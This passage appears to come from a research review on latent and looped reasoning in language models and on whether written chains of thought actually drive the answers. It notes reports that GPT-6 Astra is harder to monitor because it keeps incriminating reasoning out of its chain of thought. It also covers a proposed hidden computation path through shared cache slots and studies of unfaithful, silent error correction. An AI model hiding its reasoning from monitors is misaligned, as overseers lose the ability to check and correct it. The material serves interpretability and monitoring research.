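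The latent models' lead on ProsQA must then come from something else, probably their training, which included worked solutions that the immediate-answer models never saw. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested this by training single models to answer immediately, after written reasoning or after latent steps, using the same weights and training data for all three modes. COCONUT's advantage over immediate answers on the two logic tests disappeared, and CODI's latent and immediate scores were within 0.4 points of each other. On arithmetic, written reasoning still scored higher than latent reasoning.

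The researchers who introduced this three-mode control used it on a CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B. The model solved 36.7% of GSM8K problems when it answered immediately, 41.6% after latent steps, and 42.1% when it wrote out its reasoning. Latent steps therefore added about five points, nearly as much as writing did. But in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's comparison of separately trained models, CODI scored 26 points higher than immediate answering. The two experiments trained their models differently, so comparing these gains is only a rough guide, but the difference suggests that much of the apparent benefit of latent reasoning comes from training on worked solutions.

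### What the vectors hold

Researchers can often read the latent steps on arithmetic problems, where those steps matter. Dilgren and Wiegreffe passed each latent vector to the model's final scoring step and looked at the ten highest-scoring tokens. In one problem, the model had to work out how long someone spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top token was 30 at one latent step, 40 at a later one and 70 at the last. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a complete correct solution in the latent steps for 65% to 93% of correct answers, depending on the model.

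They also looked for solutions without knowing them in advance, by guessing a step, changing the question and checking that the decoded numbers changed to match. This method found a verified solution for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. So in these small models, latent reasoning on arithmetic resembles a shortened written solution, perhaps because the models learned it from written solutions.

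However, being able to read correct intermediate results from hidden states is weak evidence that the feedback loop computed them. In *Observable Patterns*, the pause-token model, which feeds nothing back, had correct intermediate results at its extra positions more often than CODI did. The same control undermines the well-known claim that COCONUT searches in parallel. Its developers based this claim on ProsQA, where probability spread over several possible paths and then concentrated on those that led to the target, but the pause-token model showed the same pattern.

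Replacing the vectors is more informative. Suppose a team of 3 recruits 5 people, and then every member recruits 2 more. The intermediate results are 8 and 16, and the answer is 24. In the three-mode CODI model, the third latent vector held the first result and the fifth held the second. When the researchers replaced either vector with an average taken from other problems with the same intermediate result, accuracy did not change. When the average came from problems with a different result, accuracy fell, and replacing the fifth vector sometimes changed the answer to the one implied by the new value. So the model used those numbers, but it could also work out part of the solution from the question alone, which may be why replacing a vector often did not change the answer.

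Liang and Pan traced how a much smaller CODI model solved two-step problems and found that its latent steps did more storing than calculating. They corrupted one of the inputs needed for the intermediate result, then restored hidden states from a clean run. Restoring the state at the opening marker, before the model had fed anything back, repaired every answer. Restoring the first latent step repaired about 80%, and restoring the late steps repaired none. The model had evidently computed the intermediate result in its first pass. It still needed the latent positions to deliver that result, because accuracy fell to 3.8% when Liang and Pan blocked the answer position from attending to them and the markers. But storing a number does not require the extra serial depth that latent steps are meant to provide.

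### A model that has to use its vectors

COCONUT and CODI models can attend to the question when they answer, so training may produce a solution that bypasses the latent steps. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, prevented this with a bottleneck model that reads the question, takes six latent steps and then has to answer from the six vectors alone.

They trained the bottleneck model on an extended version of ProsQA, together with four other versions of the same four-layer network. One answered immediately, one wrote a proof first, one used pause tokens, and one used latent steps but still had access to the question. The two latent models received no worked solutions, so they could not have learned their method from written reasoning. All five trained on problems that required three to six links between categories, and most did well at those lengths. On problems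 with seven to twelve links, the latent models did best, with the bottleneck model slightly ahead, and the model that wrote proofs did worst.

The other models had learned shortcuts. In the training problems, the correct category tended to have fewer statements pointing to it than the wrong one. When Cheng and Zhang reversed this difference without altering the correct path, the accuracy of the immediate-answer and pause-token models changed sharply. The proof-writing model relied on a similar clue to choose its first link. Changing these clues had little effect on the latent models.

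To find out what the latent steps were doing, Cheng and Zhang made pairs of problems that differed only in two swapped links at a chosen distance from the start, which reversed the correct answer. They ran both problems, moved one latent vector from the second run into the first and let the model continue. If the model searches outward from the starting category, a swap close to the start should affect its early vectors and a distant swap only its later ones. The bottleneck model showed this pattern. On eight-link problems with a swap at the fourth link, moving the most influential vector raised the share of answers that matched the second problem by 69.9 percentage points. The pattern was less clear in the latent model that had access to the question and absent in the pause-token model.

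Each latent step advanced the search by more than one link, so six steps could cover twelve links. Cheng and Zhang also found that eight of the network's 20 components were enough to reproduce about 91% of its choices on longer problems. One attention head retrieved the links, another component updated the set of categories reached so far, and several heads matched that set against the two options.

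This is the best evidence so far that hidden steps can carry out a real sequential method, but it is much weaker evidence that they are better than words. The written proofs in training contained only the shortest correct path, so the model had to choose the right branch in its first sentence, before searching. A written chain that recorded the whole search, including dead ends, might have done as well as the vectors. The result also comes from tiny networks trained on a single kind of puzzle. It does explain the earlier test results. COCONUT could ignore its vectors on ProsQA because it had an easier route, while the bottleneck model had no such route and so had to use its vectors.

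### Repeating layers before each token

Huginn, a looped transformer with 3.5 billion parameters, has two opening layers, four layers that it repeats and two closing layers. To produce a token, it computes

$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

$P$ stands for the opening layers, $R$ for the repeated block, $C$ for the closing layers, $r$ for the number of loops and $p$ for the scores of possible next tokens. The starting state $s_0$ is random noise. Every loop receives the output of the opening layers again, so the text continues to influence the state as it changes. The token passes through $4 + 4r$ layers in total, or 132 with 32 loops.

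Huginn's developers trained it to predict text, without the written reasoning steps that are removed during training in COCONUT and CODI. They varied the number of loops at random so that users could choose how much computation to use. Raschka, who writes about the architecture of language models, compares Huginn with Ouro, a family of looped models from ByteDance. Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, for a total of 192 layer passes. A learned gate can select which loop supplies the output, but in the released software the model always computes all four loops before selecting one.

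A looped model can still write out a chain of thought, with extra computation before every word. To measure what the loops achieve alone, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, made Huginn answer GSM8K problems immediately, without writing out its reasoning. Its accuracy was 3.1% with 4 loops, 4.8% with 16, 4.9% with 32 and 4.6% with 256. When Huginn wrote out its reasoning with 64 loops, it scored 24.9% under strict marking and 38.1% under lenient marking. The written answers used far more computation, but since the immediate answers stopped improving after 32 loops, using that extra computation for more loops would probably not have helped.

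Lu and colleagues also looked for a hidden chain of thought inside the loops. They gave Huginn short arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2, of which it solved only 19%. From the ones it solved, they selected 67 with single-digit results. If the model worked in steps, the intermediate result should become a likely token before the final answer does. Instead, both quickly became more likely in the first few loops, with the final answer ahead.

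Lu and colleagues got very different results depending on how they decoded the hidden states. When they sent the output of the fourth repeated layer straight to the final scoring step, the top tokens included "unity" and "friendships", but the top tokens were digits when they passed the same hidden state through the closing layers first. They allow that a hidden chain might exist in a form their tools missed. Huginn was also so poor at these sums that there may have been little reasoning to find. Later work has examined how its top-ranked answer changes from loop to loop, which is relevant to whether it corrects itself.

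Looped models have shown at best a modest advantage over ordinary ones. In one set of scaling experiments, a model with 410 million parameters and four loops performed about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but training it took as much computation as training one with a billion. Raschka describes a more favourable result from SMELT, a September 2026 study of models that repeat the middle half of their layers once. The researchers narrowed the layers to offset the computation added by the repetition, and added parameters elsewhere to make up for the narrowing. They estimated that this design needs 6.8% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well. An earlier study that Raschka reviews found that looping improved multi-step mathematics but hardly changed how many facts a model could store, as one would expect if loops add only computation.

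Some designs combine words and vectors. The full-bandwidth transformer of August 2026 gives each new position both the token just written and the top-layer hidden state that produced it. According to Raschka, a version with a billion parameters wrote shorter chains on competition mathematics without losing accuracy, which suggests that the hidden states replaced some of the written reasoning. The chains were no longer shorter after instruction tuning.

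### What OpenAI has disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

If OpenAI's Astra is a looped transformer, it is by far the most capable one in use. OpenAI released it on September 3, 2026, two days after The Information reported that it used recurrent depth. Kahn (2026), in Fortune's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...*, wrote that only part of the architecture looped and that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Kahn also wrote that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, which is hard to reconcile with SMELT's estimate. Looping mainly saves parameters, and each repetition still takes about as much computation as a new layer would.

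OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but this does not settle whether Astra loops. Raschka thinks it highly likely that it does, but notes that OpenAI has not confirmed it and that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's statement. The comparison also gives no absolute figure for Astra's depth, because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's architecture when it released the model in 2023.

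Of the documents released at launch, neither the data and training section of Astra's system card nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discusses architecture. The *Safety overview* does report that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. Pachocki expects monitoring to become more difficult for reasons that do not depend on architecture. In November, however, OpenAI listed some architecture changes among the things that improve reasoning without words, so architecture is surely part of the explanation.

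Astra's shorter chains of thought do not show that it loops hidden states. Raschka notes that Astra uses fewer tokens than Sol at a given level of accuracy, but Sol uses far fewer than Luna, a smaller model in the same family, and better models often make fewer false starts.

*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (2026), a post, argues that a bounded number of loops per token may limit unwritten reasoning less firmly than it seems to. A looped model stores results from each loop so that later tokens can attend to them. To save memory, Huginn can reuse a limited number of storage slots. If it runs ten loops per token with five slots, loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored, and the next token's first loop reads the result of the previous token's sixth. Each further token can extend the calculation by another five loops. Information would then get from late computation back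 to early computation without passing through a word, which an ordinary transformer does not allow, so the reasoning could continue even if the text were filler. Pachocki did not say whether Astra shares storage this way, or whether the factor of two applies to one token or to a whole response.

The post looked for signs of such a path by giving models long lists of small calculations, each updating one of four variables, and requiring only the final value. Astra could handle lists about four times as long as Sol could, and seven times as long as GPT-4 could, before its success rate fell to half. Some of this performance was guesswork, since Astra could sometimes predict the result of a long list without completing every step. On new versions of the test that ruled out the obvious tricks, including one made up entirely of swaps, Astra's lead over the other models shrank to a factor of about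 three.

A lead of this size does not require unlimited depth. In the small transformers that He and colleagues trained to track rearrangements, doubling the number of layers almost quadrupled the number of steps they could follow. Twice the depth of GPT-4 and better training could therefore explain most of Astra's lead. A commenter on the post also objected that OpenAI's public statements would be close to lies if Astra did share its storage between loops.

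OpenAI also did not make clear at the launch whether it had trained Astra to use more loops than the model now runs. This matters because the number of loops is much easier to change than the number of layers. Anyone who runs Huginn, for example, can choose 8, 32 or 64 loops.

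## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

A reasoning model may write hundreds of steps even if its hidden states determined the answer at the start. Researchers call this performative reasoning when the text continues as if the question were still open. To detect it, some try to find out when the answer was determined, either by probing the hidden states or by stopping the model partway and prompting it for an answer. Others change the written steps and check whether the answer changes.

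### Reading the answer before the text gives it

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The models answered four-option questions from a corrected version of MMLU and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. At successive points in each chain of thought, the researchers used three methods to predict which option the model would finally choose:

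- An attention probe read the hidden states of all the tokens so far at one layer, having learned in training which of them to weight most.
- For a forced answer, the researchers cut the chain off and made the model name an option immediately.
- A monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text so far and judged which option it pointed to. Its instructions were not to solve the question itself, and to abstain if the text gave no clear sign.

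On MMLU, attention probes, which combine hidden states from many positions, predicted R1's final choice with 88% accuracy, averaged over all points in the chain. Probes that read one hidden state at a time reached only 32%, hardly better than the 28% of probes trained on random labels. So R1 does not keep its current answer in an easily readable form at every token.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the chain, long before the monitor was. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started low and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured how fast each method improved along the chain. For R1, the slopes for the probe and the monitor differed by 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. They conclude that R1's reasoning is often performative on MMLU, where most questions require only recall, and genuine on GPQA-Diamond.

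These figures compare rates of improvement, not accuracy. A value near zero means that the probe and the monitor improved at about the same rate, even if one was much more accurate throughout. The contrast is weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227, perhaps because the researchers had trained its probe only on MMLU and it worked poorly on the harder questions. The monitor's instruction to abstain surely also widened the gap on MMLU. But the forced answers don't involve the monitor, and they show that R1 could usually name its final choice almost immediately.

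A model could stop reasoning early if its answer is already available. When Boppana and colleagues ended R1's reasoning as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, they kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU with 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens, so much of the text was dispensable on hard questions too. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in several families of reasoning model. The answer typically went from a series of passing guesses to a stable choice well before the reasoning ended, often in a single step. Stopping there shortened chains by up to 55% with negligible loss. The answer can therefore depend on the early part of a chain without depending on the long part that follows.

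### Changes of mind in the text and in the probe

R1 and GPT-OSS write phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" less often when the answer is already settled, which suggests that the text is not pure performance. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every step at which R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from beginning to end. These responses contained 0.020 such events per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. Reconsiderations occurred at rates of 0.015 and 0.033, and backtracking, which was rare, at 0.001 and 0.003. The pattern was similar for GPT-OSS, with 0.053 events per step in high-confidence responses and 0.096 in the others.

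On average, then, these turns indicate real uncertainty. But R1 still produced them at nearly half the usual rate when the probe was confident throughout, so the paper's abstract is too strong in describing them as occurring "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction.

Boppana and colleagues found no consistent order between reconsiderations in the text and shifts in the probe's output. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift as in stretches without one, which suggests that the text followed an internal change. The pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, results for GPT-OSS conflicted, and the trends depended on how many steps the researchers counted. They could not establish whether R1 changes its answer because of what it has written or writes about a change that has already happened.

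### A readable answer is not always a settled one

In one example, R1 had to work out the output of a print statement in Python 3. The probe initially predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% after R1 had gone through the options. At step 38, R1 considered the differences between the two versions, and both R1 and the probe switched to another answer. On a question about the phrase "New World Order", the probe's confidence stayed above 90% while R1 went through all four options three times. Since the probe reached 90% confidence in both cases, only the rest of the chain showed whether the answer would change.

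*Reasoning Theater* used both forced answers and probes, which can give different results. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) examined calculations that involve carrying digits. Information about the carries could be recovered with probes at the prompt, even more successfully than during the chain. Yet the answer the model gave when asked directly changed considerably during the chain and usually became stably correct only near the end. The hidden states contained useful information that the model was not yet turning into the right output.

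A probe may also pick up the word the model is about to write. When a model compares several candidates in its text, the hidden state just before each name has to contain enough information to produce that name. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several named candidates. They examined the hidden states at the token just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. From these hidden states, one probe identified the candidate about to appear with 96.6% accuracy, while another identified the final answer with 22.1% accuracy, close to the chance level of 18.6%. Accuracy on the final answer was still at chance 16 tokens before the model wrote it in the conclusion, but reached 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

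This problem probably does not explain the early answers on MMLU. Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with a probe that read the whole chain so far, and they could decode the final answer much more easily than the next candidate. The model, task and type of probe all differed from those in the puzzle experiment, so they could not tell which difference reversed the result.

### Answers that form during the writing

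*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki et al., 2026) examines how models solve short arithmetic problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Given three worked examples, the models wrote out the steps and got nearly every answer right. The researchers trained a separate probe for each variable at every position and layer. On problems of this form, the best probes on Qwen2.5-7B identified B only 50.5% of the time and A 17.9% of the time before the chain began. During the chain, these figures rose to 100% and 97.4%. The probes could first read each value a few tokens before the model wrote it. The other eight models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, behaved similarly.

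A probe that reads a single position can miss information, as the comparison of probes on R1 showed. But Kudo and colleagues also patched hidden states from one problem into another. Patching them at the written steps could change the final answer, while patching them at the question could not. Each written step depended on the one before it, and the answer depended mainly on the later steps.

Even a small model can add 2 and 3 in one pass, but these models often had not done so before they began writing. The worked examples placed the sum in a later step, so the models may have learned to delay the addition until then. Models can therefore depend on written steps even for calculations they could complete in one pass.

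Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared hidden states with text across nine models and seven sets of problems. After each reasoning step, they passed hidden states to the model's output layer and counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3. They also checked whether the answer had already appeared in the text. The two signals agreed on 61.9% of steps. Their detectors flagged about 168,000 mismatches, 58% of which came at steps where the internal signal hardly changed. The researchers interpret these as text written after the model had committed.

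The researchers support this reading by showing that the committed answer never changed during such steps. That check is partly circular, because they chose the steps for their lack of change. Replacing the text is a better test. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 points when they replaced these steps with text from elsewhere, whereas replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting the chain at such a step also gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step.

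The 61.9% figure is less reliable. A threshold of 0.3 is low for ProsQA, because a model that has not yet settled on an answer could give each of the two options a probability near 0.5. Agreement was also lowest on this task, falling to 4.4% for one model. However, Li and colleagues report that their overall results hold for thresholds up to 0.5. Their method also uses the model's next-token predictions, so it is open to the confusion that Han and colleagues described.

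### Cutting the text and planting mistakes

Lanham and colleagues introduced several of the standard editing tests in 2023, in the same paper as their experiment with dots. In one test, called early answering, they cut off the chain of thought after each sentence and asked the model for its answer. In another, they replaced one sentence with a version containing a mistake and let the model continue from there. On three of the eight multiple-choice tasks, the chain changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time, but on a set of algebra problems it did so more than 60% of the time. Larger models tended to depend less on the chain.

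Editing a written solution can give a false impression of which steps contain the decisive computation. Many worked solutions to school mathematics problems end with a sentence that states the answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave Qwen 2.5 3B complete solutions from GSM8K and corrupted the last third of each one, which reduced accuracy by 76 points. When Garcia removed only the sentence stating the answer and repeated the test, the corruption reduced accuracy by 4 points.

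In another experiment, Garcia left the reasoning correct and added a wrong final answer. Several models with about 7 billion parameters then answered almost every question wrong. Larger models were misled less often. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 followed the wrong answer 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5 32B did so 1% of the time. Yet when Garcia probed models as they wrote their own solutions, fewer than 5% of answers were determined early. A small model can evidently compute an answer step by step when it writes a solution, but copy the last line when it reads one. Garcia recommends testing whether the model can answer from the question alone, checking where the text states the answer, and corrupting every part of the chain before drawing conclusions about any one part.

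### Deleting one step at a time

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, March 2026) tested 16 models by deleting one sentence at a time from each chain of thought and asking the model for its answer again. The paper calls the percentage of deletions that changed the answer "necessity". The table gives necessity for six of the models on labeling film reviews as positive or negative and on GSM8K.

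| Model | Film reviews | GSM8K |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 4.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 | 1.4 |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1.4 | 15.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 39.8 | 91.3 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 88.3 | 87.5 |

Basu and Chakraborty distinguish three modes of reasoning. They call it genuine if the chain raises accuracy and individual steps matter, decorative if neither is true, and scaffolding if the chain raises accuracy but no particular step seems to matter, as with Kimi on GSM8K. They believe reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks produces genuine reasoning.

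A low score on this test is weak evidence that a model ignored its reasoning. The prompt repeated the question, so the model could work out the missing step again. It could also often recover that step from the remaining steps, since a later line of a calculation usually contains the result of an earlier one. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports this problem, finding that models could still reach the correct answer after the researchers removed an important step.

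Basu and Chakraborty reply that redundancy on this scale is implausible. They argue that if a model has $k$ independent routes to an answer, removing one step can disrupt at most $1/k$ of them, so GPT-5.4's score of 0.1% would require a thousand routes. The argument fails because a model with only two complete routes can lose any one step and still reach the answer by the other route. If the model can answer without the chain, then answering directly from the question is one of those routes.

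The high scores are also questionable. When o4-mini saw a film review and one sentence of its reasoning, it repeated its original answer only 1.6% of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers should have matched about 50% of the time, so many replies were probably empty or unreadable to the software. If the same happened after deletions, those replies would have counted as changed answers and raised the necessity score. Kimi's 3% accuracy on the reviews without a chain of thought is suspicious for the same reason. The researchers found and corrected one such error themselves, after which Claude's score for sorting news articles by topic fell from 73% to 3.5% and its accuracy rose from 27% to 86%.

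The role of reinforcement learning is also uncertain. DeepSeek trained its distilled models on text from R1, not with reinforcement learning. Basu and Chakraborty classified Grok-4 as lacking such training because of how it behaved in the test, so its low score can't count as evidence for their explanation.

### Letting the model continue from a planted mistake

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, avoided some of these problems by making the model continue its own chain. They started from chains that had led to correct answers, changed one step, deleted everything after it and let the model write the rest. Sometimes they altered a number or an operation, and sometimes they wrote that a wrong option was clearly right or ruled out the correct one. The table shows how often the model then gave a wrong answer, with its ordinary accuracy in brackets. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection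 of difficult puzzles in logic, language and arithmetic.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9 (86.5) | 22.3 (74.8) | 40.9 (57.9) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 (55.3) | 62.8 (40.8) | 65.5 (40.1) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1 (38.5) | 2.7 (52.4) | 16.8 (20.2) |

For Gemma and Llama, mistakes led to wrong answers more often on harder tasks. The kind of mistake mattered much less. For Gemma, mistakes in words rather than numbers led to wrong answers 6.5% of the time on GSM8K, and changed numbers did so 64.5% of the time on the multi-step arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard. The distilled R1 model resisted mistakes on all three sets, and its results did not follow the order of difficulty. Training on reasoning may have made it more likely to check and repair a planted mistake, which is separate from whether it depends on the text.

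The 40.9% figure is probably too high, because the scoring software sometimes failed to recognise correct answers on BIG-Bench Hard. Two human annotators found wrong answers in only 24% of a random sample, compared with the paper's 44% for the same sample. The benchmarks still ranked in the same order, however, with 15% for MMLU and none for GSM8K.

It is less clear what these results show about computation. Within MMLU, wrong answers ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. A long calculation is of little use for recalling a fact, so the high rate for global facts is unlikely to mean that the model needed its chain to work out the answer. More likely, the model was uncertain of the facts and followed confident false statements about them. The test measures how much the text can sway the answer, and an uncertain model is easier to sway whether or not it needed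 the written steps.

### Replacing the hidden states behind a step

Activation patching can change what a reasoning step contributes without changing its words. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave models invented facts of the form "The r of X is Y" and questions that required two to six lookups. Qwen3-4B stated the result of each lookup. The researchers then altered one fact, ran the model again and copied the hidden states for the altered step into the original run. If later steps use that result, the final answer should change to a specific name that the researchers could predict. This test is stricter than counting any changed answer as evidence, because a patch that merely disrupts the model's computation will rarely produce the predicted name.

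When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane patched layer 8, the predicted name appeared in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they patched a random position. Patching the fact in the prompt produced the name 83% of the time, so the written steps had almost as much influence as the facts. Changing the written result, as in ordinary editing tests, succeeded in 88.2% of cases. The researchers conclude that text editing exaggerates how much a model depends on its steps, most of all on two-step questions, where editing and patching differed by 20 points.

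Another explanation seems at least as likely. Patching one layer leaves the original word in place at the layers below, where later positions can still use it, while editing replaces the word at every layer. Patching may therefore be the less complete intervention, so its failures don't establish that the model ignored the step. Under either explanation, the model used most of its written results on this task.

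### Resampling instead of editing

An edited chain contains text that the model might never have written. Resampling avoids this by having the model continue many times from a point in the chain. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan and colleagues sampled 100 continuations per sentence. They measured a sentence's effect by comparing the distribution of final answers when the model wrote that sentence with the distribution when it wrote something different in its place. Sentences that set out a plan or returned to an earlier point had the most influence.

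A model may also write a deleted idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues dealt with this in *Thought Branches* (2025) by resampling until the idea no longer returned. Important planning statements were hard to remove, but removing them had large effects. In decisions such as whether to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario, inserting handwritten sentences had smaller and less stable effects than selecting sentences the model produced itself.

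Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, express the importance of a step as its advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the chance that the model reaches its original final answer if it continues from the text $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is that chance after it has also written step $a$. The researchers estimated both from 50 continuations at each step of solutions to mathematics problems. They counted a step as consequential if it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Only 1.8% of steps were consequential in solutions by Qwen3-1.7B without its thinking mode, and the share was even lower with thinking mode on.

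The wording of a step gives little indication of how much it affects the answer. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and its chance of reaching the final answer did not change. When it later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, the chance rose from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the consequential steps from the text. The best scored only about a ninth of what was achievable given the noise in the estimates. Models trained for the task reached about half of the achievable score on wrong solutions, but only 10% to 20% on correct ones.

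Some of those 98% of steps may still have been necessary, because the measure finds only the points at which an uncertain outcome became less uncertain. Suppose a model evaluating a logical formula always works out a certain subexpression correctly. It needs the result, and a different value there might make the answer wrong. But the chance of a correct answer was already close to 100% before it wrote that step, so the step's advantage is zero.

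Du and colleagues overlook this when they interpret the effect of thinking. With thinking on, the share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. They infer that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began to respond. But every continuation they sampled still contained the rest of the written solution. A high chance of success at the first step means the model reliably solves the problem by writing out the solution. Only forcing an answer at that point could show whether it already had the solution.

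### How far difficulty explains the results

Task difficulty explains many of these differences. R1's answers were available early on MMLU and emerged more gradually on GPQA-Diamond. Gemma and Llama were more likely to follow a planted mistake on harder tasks. Du and colleagues found at least one consequential step in nearly every solution to problems from AIME, a demanding math competition, but less often in solutions to GSM8K problems.

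Whether a question is hard enough to require written steps depends on the model, so text that one model needs to write can be performative when another model writes it. Boppana and colleagues also probed smaller models distilled from R1 on the same MMLU questions. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, a probe could hardly predict the model's answer at the start of the chain, and the probe's accuracy rose sharply only in the second half. For the full R1, the accuracy was high almost immediately.

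Accuracy with a chain of thought is a poor measure of this kind of difficulty. The models that Kudo and colleagues tested solved nearly all the arithmetic problems, so the problems were easy by that measure, but the models still computed the answers as they wrote. In the lookup experiments, adding steps did not make models depend more on the text. Qwen3-4B used its stated results at about the same rate as the number of lookups rose from two to six. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rate fell from 68% to 30%, perhaps because it was losing track of the problem. A task can become too hard for a model to solve either in writing or in its hidden states.

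No-CoT performance is a better guide to whether the answer depends on the written steps. If a model can answer a question immediately, its chain may be performative, and changing the text will often leave the answer the same. If it can solve the problem only in writing, it must need some of the steps. This fits the results for R1 and explains why Kimi's low necessity score would be puzzling if its accuracy without a chain really were 2%. No-CoT performance isn't a reliable guide in every case, since Kudo and colleagues' models wrote out even 2 + 3.

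One result appears to contradict this account. Li and colleagues compared when the answer appeared in the hidden states with when it appeared in the text. Across 35 combinations of model and task, the two times tended to match less well when chain of thought raised accuracy more (a correlation of −0.42). But the association depended heavily on ProsQA, and it was no longer statistically significant when they compared ranks instead of scores. The times can also differ when the answer depends on the written steps, because a model may need ten steps to find an answer and then write ten more before stating it.

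If a model's accuracy without chain-of-thought is a good guide to whether its answers depend on the written steps, then fewer of today's hard questions will depend on them as models improve. GPQA-Diamond was the hard set for R1, but GPT-6 Astra answers most of its questions correctly without writing anything, so much of Astra's written reasoning on them may be as performative as R1's was on MMLU.

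## Making, noticing and correcting errors in written reasoning

In Jia and Mu's experiment, planted mistakes rarely misled the distilled R1 model, perhaps because it had learned to check its own text. Checking is one of the more plausible reasons for a model to write down its steps. But a correct final answer doesn't show that the model checked them.

Researchers can test separately whether a model makes an error in its written reasoning, notices it and recovers from it. They confirm the error by comparing the written step with the correct value. If the model notices its errors, some feature of its text or hidden states must appear more often after wrong steps than after right ones, so the word "wait" is not evidence of noticing if the model writes it equally often after both. If noticing causes the recovery, suppressing the model's reaction to the error should prevent the recovery.

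### How a written error can help or harm

Suppose a model has to work out how many legs three spiders have and writes "3 × 8 = 22". Because the 22 becomes part of the input, every layer can compare it with the 3 and the 8, and the model can write that the product should be 24. If an error arises in one of the last layers and never reaches the text, the model has almost no layers left in which to detect it.

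The written 22 can also do harm, because an ordinary language model can't erase what it has written. Later steps draw on the 22, and pretraining taught the model to continue a text consistently, so "22 legs" becomes a likely next phrase. Writing makes longer calculations possible, but longer calculations need more correction. If a model got each step right 99% of the time and never repaired a mistake, only 37% of its 100-step chains would be free of errors.

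### Silent recovery from planted errors

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, measured how often models recover from errors in their written reasoning. They took correct solutions by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B to school arithmetic problems. In each solution, they changed a number that the final answer depended on, deleted everything after it and let the same model continue. Annotators then sorted the recoveries.

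The table gives the results for GSM8K as percentages of all altered solutions. In a visible recovery, the model pointed out the error, redid the calculation or wrote the correct number straight after the wrong one. In a silent recovery, it reached the right answer even though the text continued without acknowledging the error, or became incoherent after it.

| Model | Number raised by 1: visible | Number raised by 1: silent | Number raised by 101: visible | Number raised by 101: silent |
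|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 50.7 | 28.4 | 81.1 | 16.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.7 | 65.0 | 1.8 | 87.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.6 | 29.2 | 7.0 | 72.3 |

GPT-4 mostly corrected itself visibly in its written reasoning, while Claude 3 Opus recovered even from most small errors but hardly ever showed the correction. Yee and colleagues call visible recoveries faithful and silent ones unfaithful. They also count a recovery as faithful when the model simply redid the calculation, so even faithful recoveries don't always include an explicit statement that there was a mistake.

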